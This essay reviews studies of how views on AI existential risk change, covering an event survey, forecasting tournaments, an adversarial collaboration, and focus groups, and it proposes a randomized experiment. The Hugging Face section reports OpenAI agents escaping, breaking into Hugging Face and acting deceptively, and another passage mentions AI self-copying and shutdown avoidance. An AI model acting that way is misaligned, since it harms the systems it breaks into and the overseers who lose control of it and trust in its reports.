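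*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after a public event. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, though the paper's table leaves out the one person who had never heard of the argument.

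| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if newcomers lacked some of the steps and Soares supplied them. But all the groups started with about the same estimates, and by the end the newcomers tended to be the most worried. If learning the argument made people permanently more worried, the attendees who already knew it well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps a first hearing raises people's estimates and later objections lower them again. The newcomers who chose to attend a talk with such an alarming title may also have already been unusually worried for newcomers.

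Soares and Kestin studied their own event without a comparison group. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who wanted them to. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. There was no follow-up survey a month later.

### Four months of debate among forecasters

Even an hour may be too short for an argument with so many steps. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects related to existential risk or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast dangers to humanity, explained their reasoning, and could win money by persuading others.

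According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the original hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. Instead, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's mind much. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. This pattern doesn't have to reflect bias, since someone who expects superhuman AI in 2045 has no reason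 to predict anything extreme for 2024.

The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were about its long-run risks. Yudkowsky warned of a similar mistake, in which speakers underestimate how far an audience is from their conclusion.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time he had forgotten much of his own reasoning. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament did not simply compare knowledge with forecasting skill.

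### Eight weeks with people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more direct contact. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

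The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates.

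The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the main reason they disagree. One commenter noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission matters because people who multiply the probabilities of the steps towards disaster will tend to estimate a low risk, and those who do the same with the steps towards survival will tend to estimate a high one.

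Despite their different estimates, the worried and sceptical groups both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics) of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

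These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar once AI became much more capable than people. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the results disagreed about whether this was a weakness. One pointed out that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people who have predicted well in the past probably isn't good enough.

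People other than forecasters also rarely change their minds this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run an experiment together to test their disagreement, but people who disagree about human extinction can't.

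### Whether more time would close the gap

After 80 hours of study, the sceptics could restate most of the argument but still thought the risk was tiny. That much study should have removed most of the inferential distance, so it was probably not the main obstacle. Time and explanation may therefore clarify the disagreement without resolving it.

Explaining the argument to the public, for instance in a lecture, may still be worthwhile, even though another month of debate between specialists isn't. The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so it left out those who were easiest to persuade. Most people have never studied the argument, and the Harvard audience suggests that some of them would change their views if they heard it.

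Neither side has earned much deference from its record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while the experts had given it 24.6%. A rationalist can fairly say that assuming slow change has made the sceptics' forecasts about AI worse. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-term risk they saw.

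The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would revise their estimates if someone demonstrated that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown.

Even a good demonstration might leave sceptics far from the worried group. Suppose a sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance sees evidence that is three times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. He should move to about 0.36%. To reach 20%, he would need evidence that is about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

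### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. This gave researchers a chance to see how ordinary Americans respond to a real demonstration of AI risk.

Engagious, the American firm behind the *Swing Voter Project*, tests messages for businesses and advocacy campaigns. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results of two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in such groups turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script.

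The first script supported its claim about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced those warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risks plausible instead of dismissing them as scaremongering.

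Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the results don't establish that events persuade people whom speakers can't. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have felt silly for taking it seriously. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't liked, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which they liked better. By making the script more appealing, these changes could have made participants more receptive to everything in it.

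The groups were presumably small, as focus groups usually are, but Engagious doesn't publish the number of participants or their dial scores. It doesn't name a client either, so readers can't tell if whoever paid for the work wanted a particular answer. The second round took place a few weeks after the first, and there was more news about AI in between.

The break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems during a test, but much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control permanently. Horrified participants may not have made that distinction. When they heard about the break-in, they mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the machine's motives need no explanation.

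In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, to the general idea of more regulation.

### What the four explanations predicted

The view that people lack the background fits the Harvard newcomers best. It also fits *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, although people who already find the danger plausible may be the ones who read about it. The forecasters are the hardest case for this view, because its defenders would have to say what the sceptics still lacked after 80 hours.

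Kahan's theory fit the first round of focus groups better than the second. In the first, liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the same warnings from the same three men. By then, worry about AI ending humanity had risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In the second round, both groups accepted the account of the break-in. Kahan could reply that no party had yet taken a position on Hugging Face, so people could accept the story without risking disapproval from their own side. If so, the story should become less persuasive to one side once a party leader mocks it.

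The forecasters also gave him some support. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect loyalty to their peers, but it could also be sensible, because a well-informed colleague's opinion is evidence.

If rationalist culture explains the gap, other people should resist long theoretical arguments more than concrete cases. The sceptical forecasters said they did, and the focus groups seemed to. The worried forecasters also wrongly believed that others shared their fears, which would make sense if they belonged to a community whose members mostly talk to one another. But none of these studies compared rationalists with outsiders who had thought about AI for as long, so they can't show that the culture caused the gap.

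The focus groups also leave the role of trust unclear. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, which could explain why conservatives ignored their warnings, but not why liberals listened. Listeners need less trust to accept an account of an event, because they can check whether it happened, but they still have to trust whoever tells them what it means.

### Separating the speaker, the argument and the event

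Engagious replaced three speakers with one event, so we can't tell whether conservatives reacted to the speakers being removed or to the event being added. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* did separate two possible causes. It tested whether a chatbot that presents evidence against conspiracy theories persuades people through the evidence or because they see a chatbot as neutral. The dialogues still reduced belief in the theories when people thought they were talking to a human.

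A similar experiment on AI risk could give everyone the same warning that AI might cause human extinction and randomly vary four things:

- The speaker is a Republican or a Democrat.
- The speaker owns shares in an AI company, or sold them at a loss before speaking out.
- The warning comes with the six-step argument, or with a passage of the same length that gives no reasons.
- An account of the Hugging Face break-in describes it as something that happened, or as something that could happen.

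These choices produce 16 versions of the warning, but the experiment wouldn't need a large group for each one. To measure the effect of the argument, for example, researchers would compare everyone who read it with everyone who didn't, regardless of the speaker or the event. With about 3,100 participants, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if any one feature changed the share of people who are worried by 5 points. If half the participants were liberal and half conservative, researchers could also detect a 10-point difference between the two groups' reactions.

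The missing-background view predicts that the argument will have the largest effect, mainly on people who can restate it afterwards. Kahan's theory predicts that the speaker's party will matter most, and the view that people judge the speaker predicts that the shares will matter most. If an event persuades because it is real, reading that the break-in happened should have more effect than reading the same story as a possibility.

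Researchers shouldn't ask for an estimate before the warning, because people may repeat their first answer, and random assignment makes the first question unnecessary. They should ask half of the participants for percentages and the other half for odds. They should also ask again a month later, and tell everyone at the end which parts of the story were true.

This experiment wouldn't explain why rationalists react differently, because they already know the argument. For that, researchers would need an equally long argument about a danger no participant had heard of, which they could show to LessWrong readers, engineers who have never visited the site, and other adults. If the LessWrong readers were more persuaded than the engineers, their shared way of thinking would be a better explanation than technical training. If both groups were equally persuaded, and more than the other adults, the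 training or the kind of person who chooses it would explain more. Half of the participants should get an argument with a hidden flaw, because being easily persuaded is an advantage only when the argument is sound.
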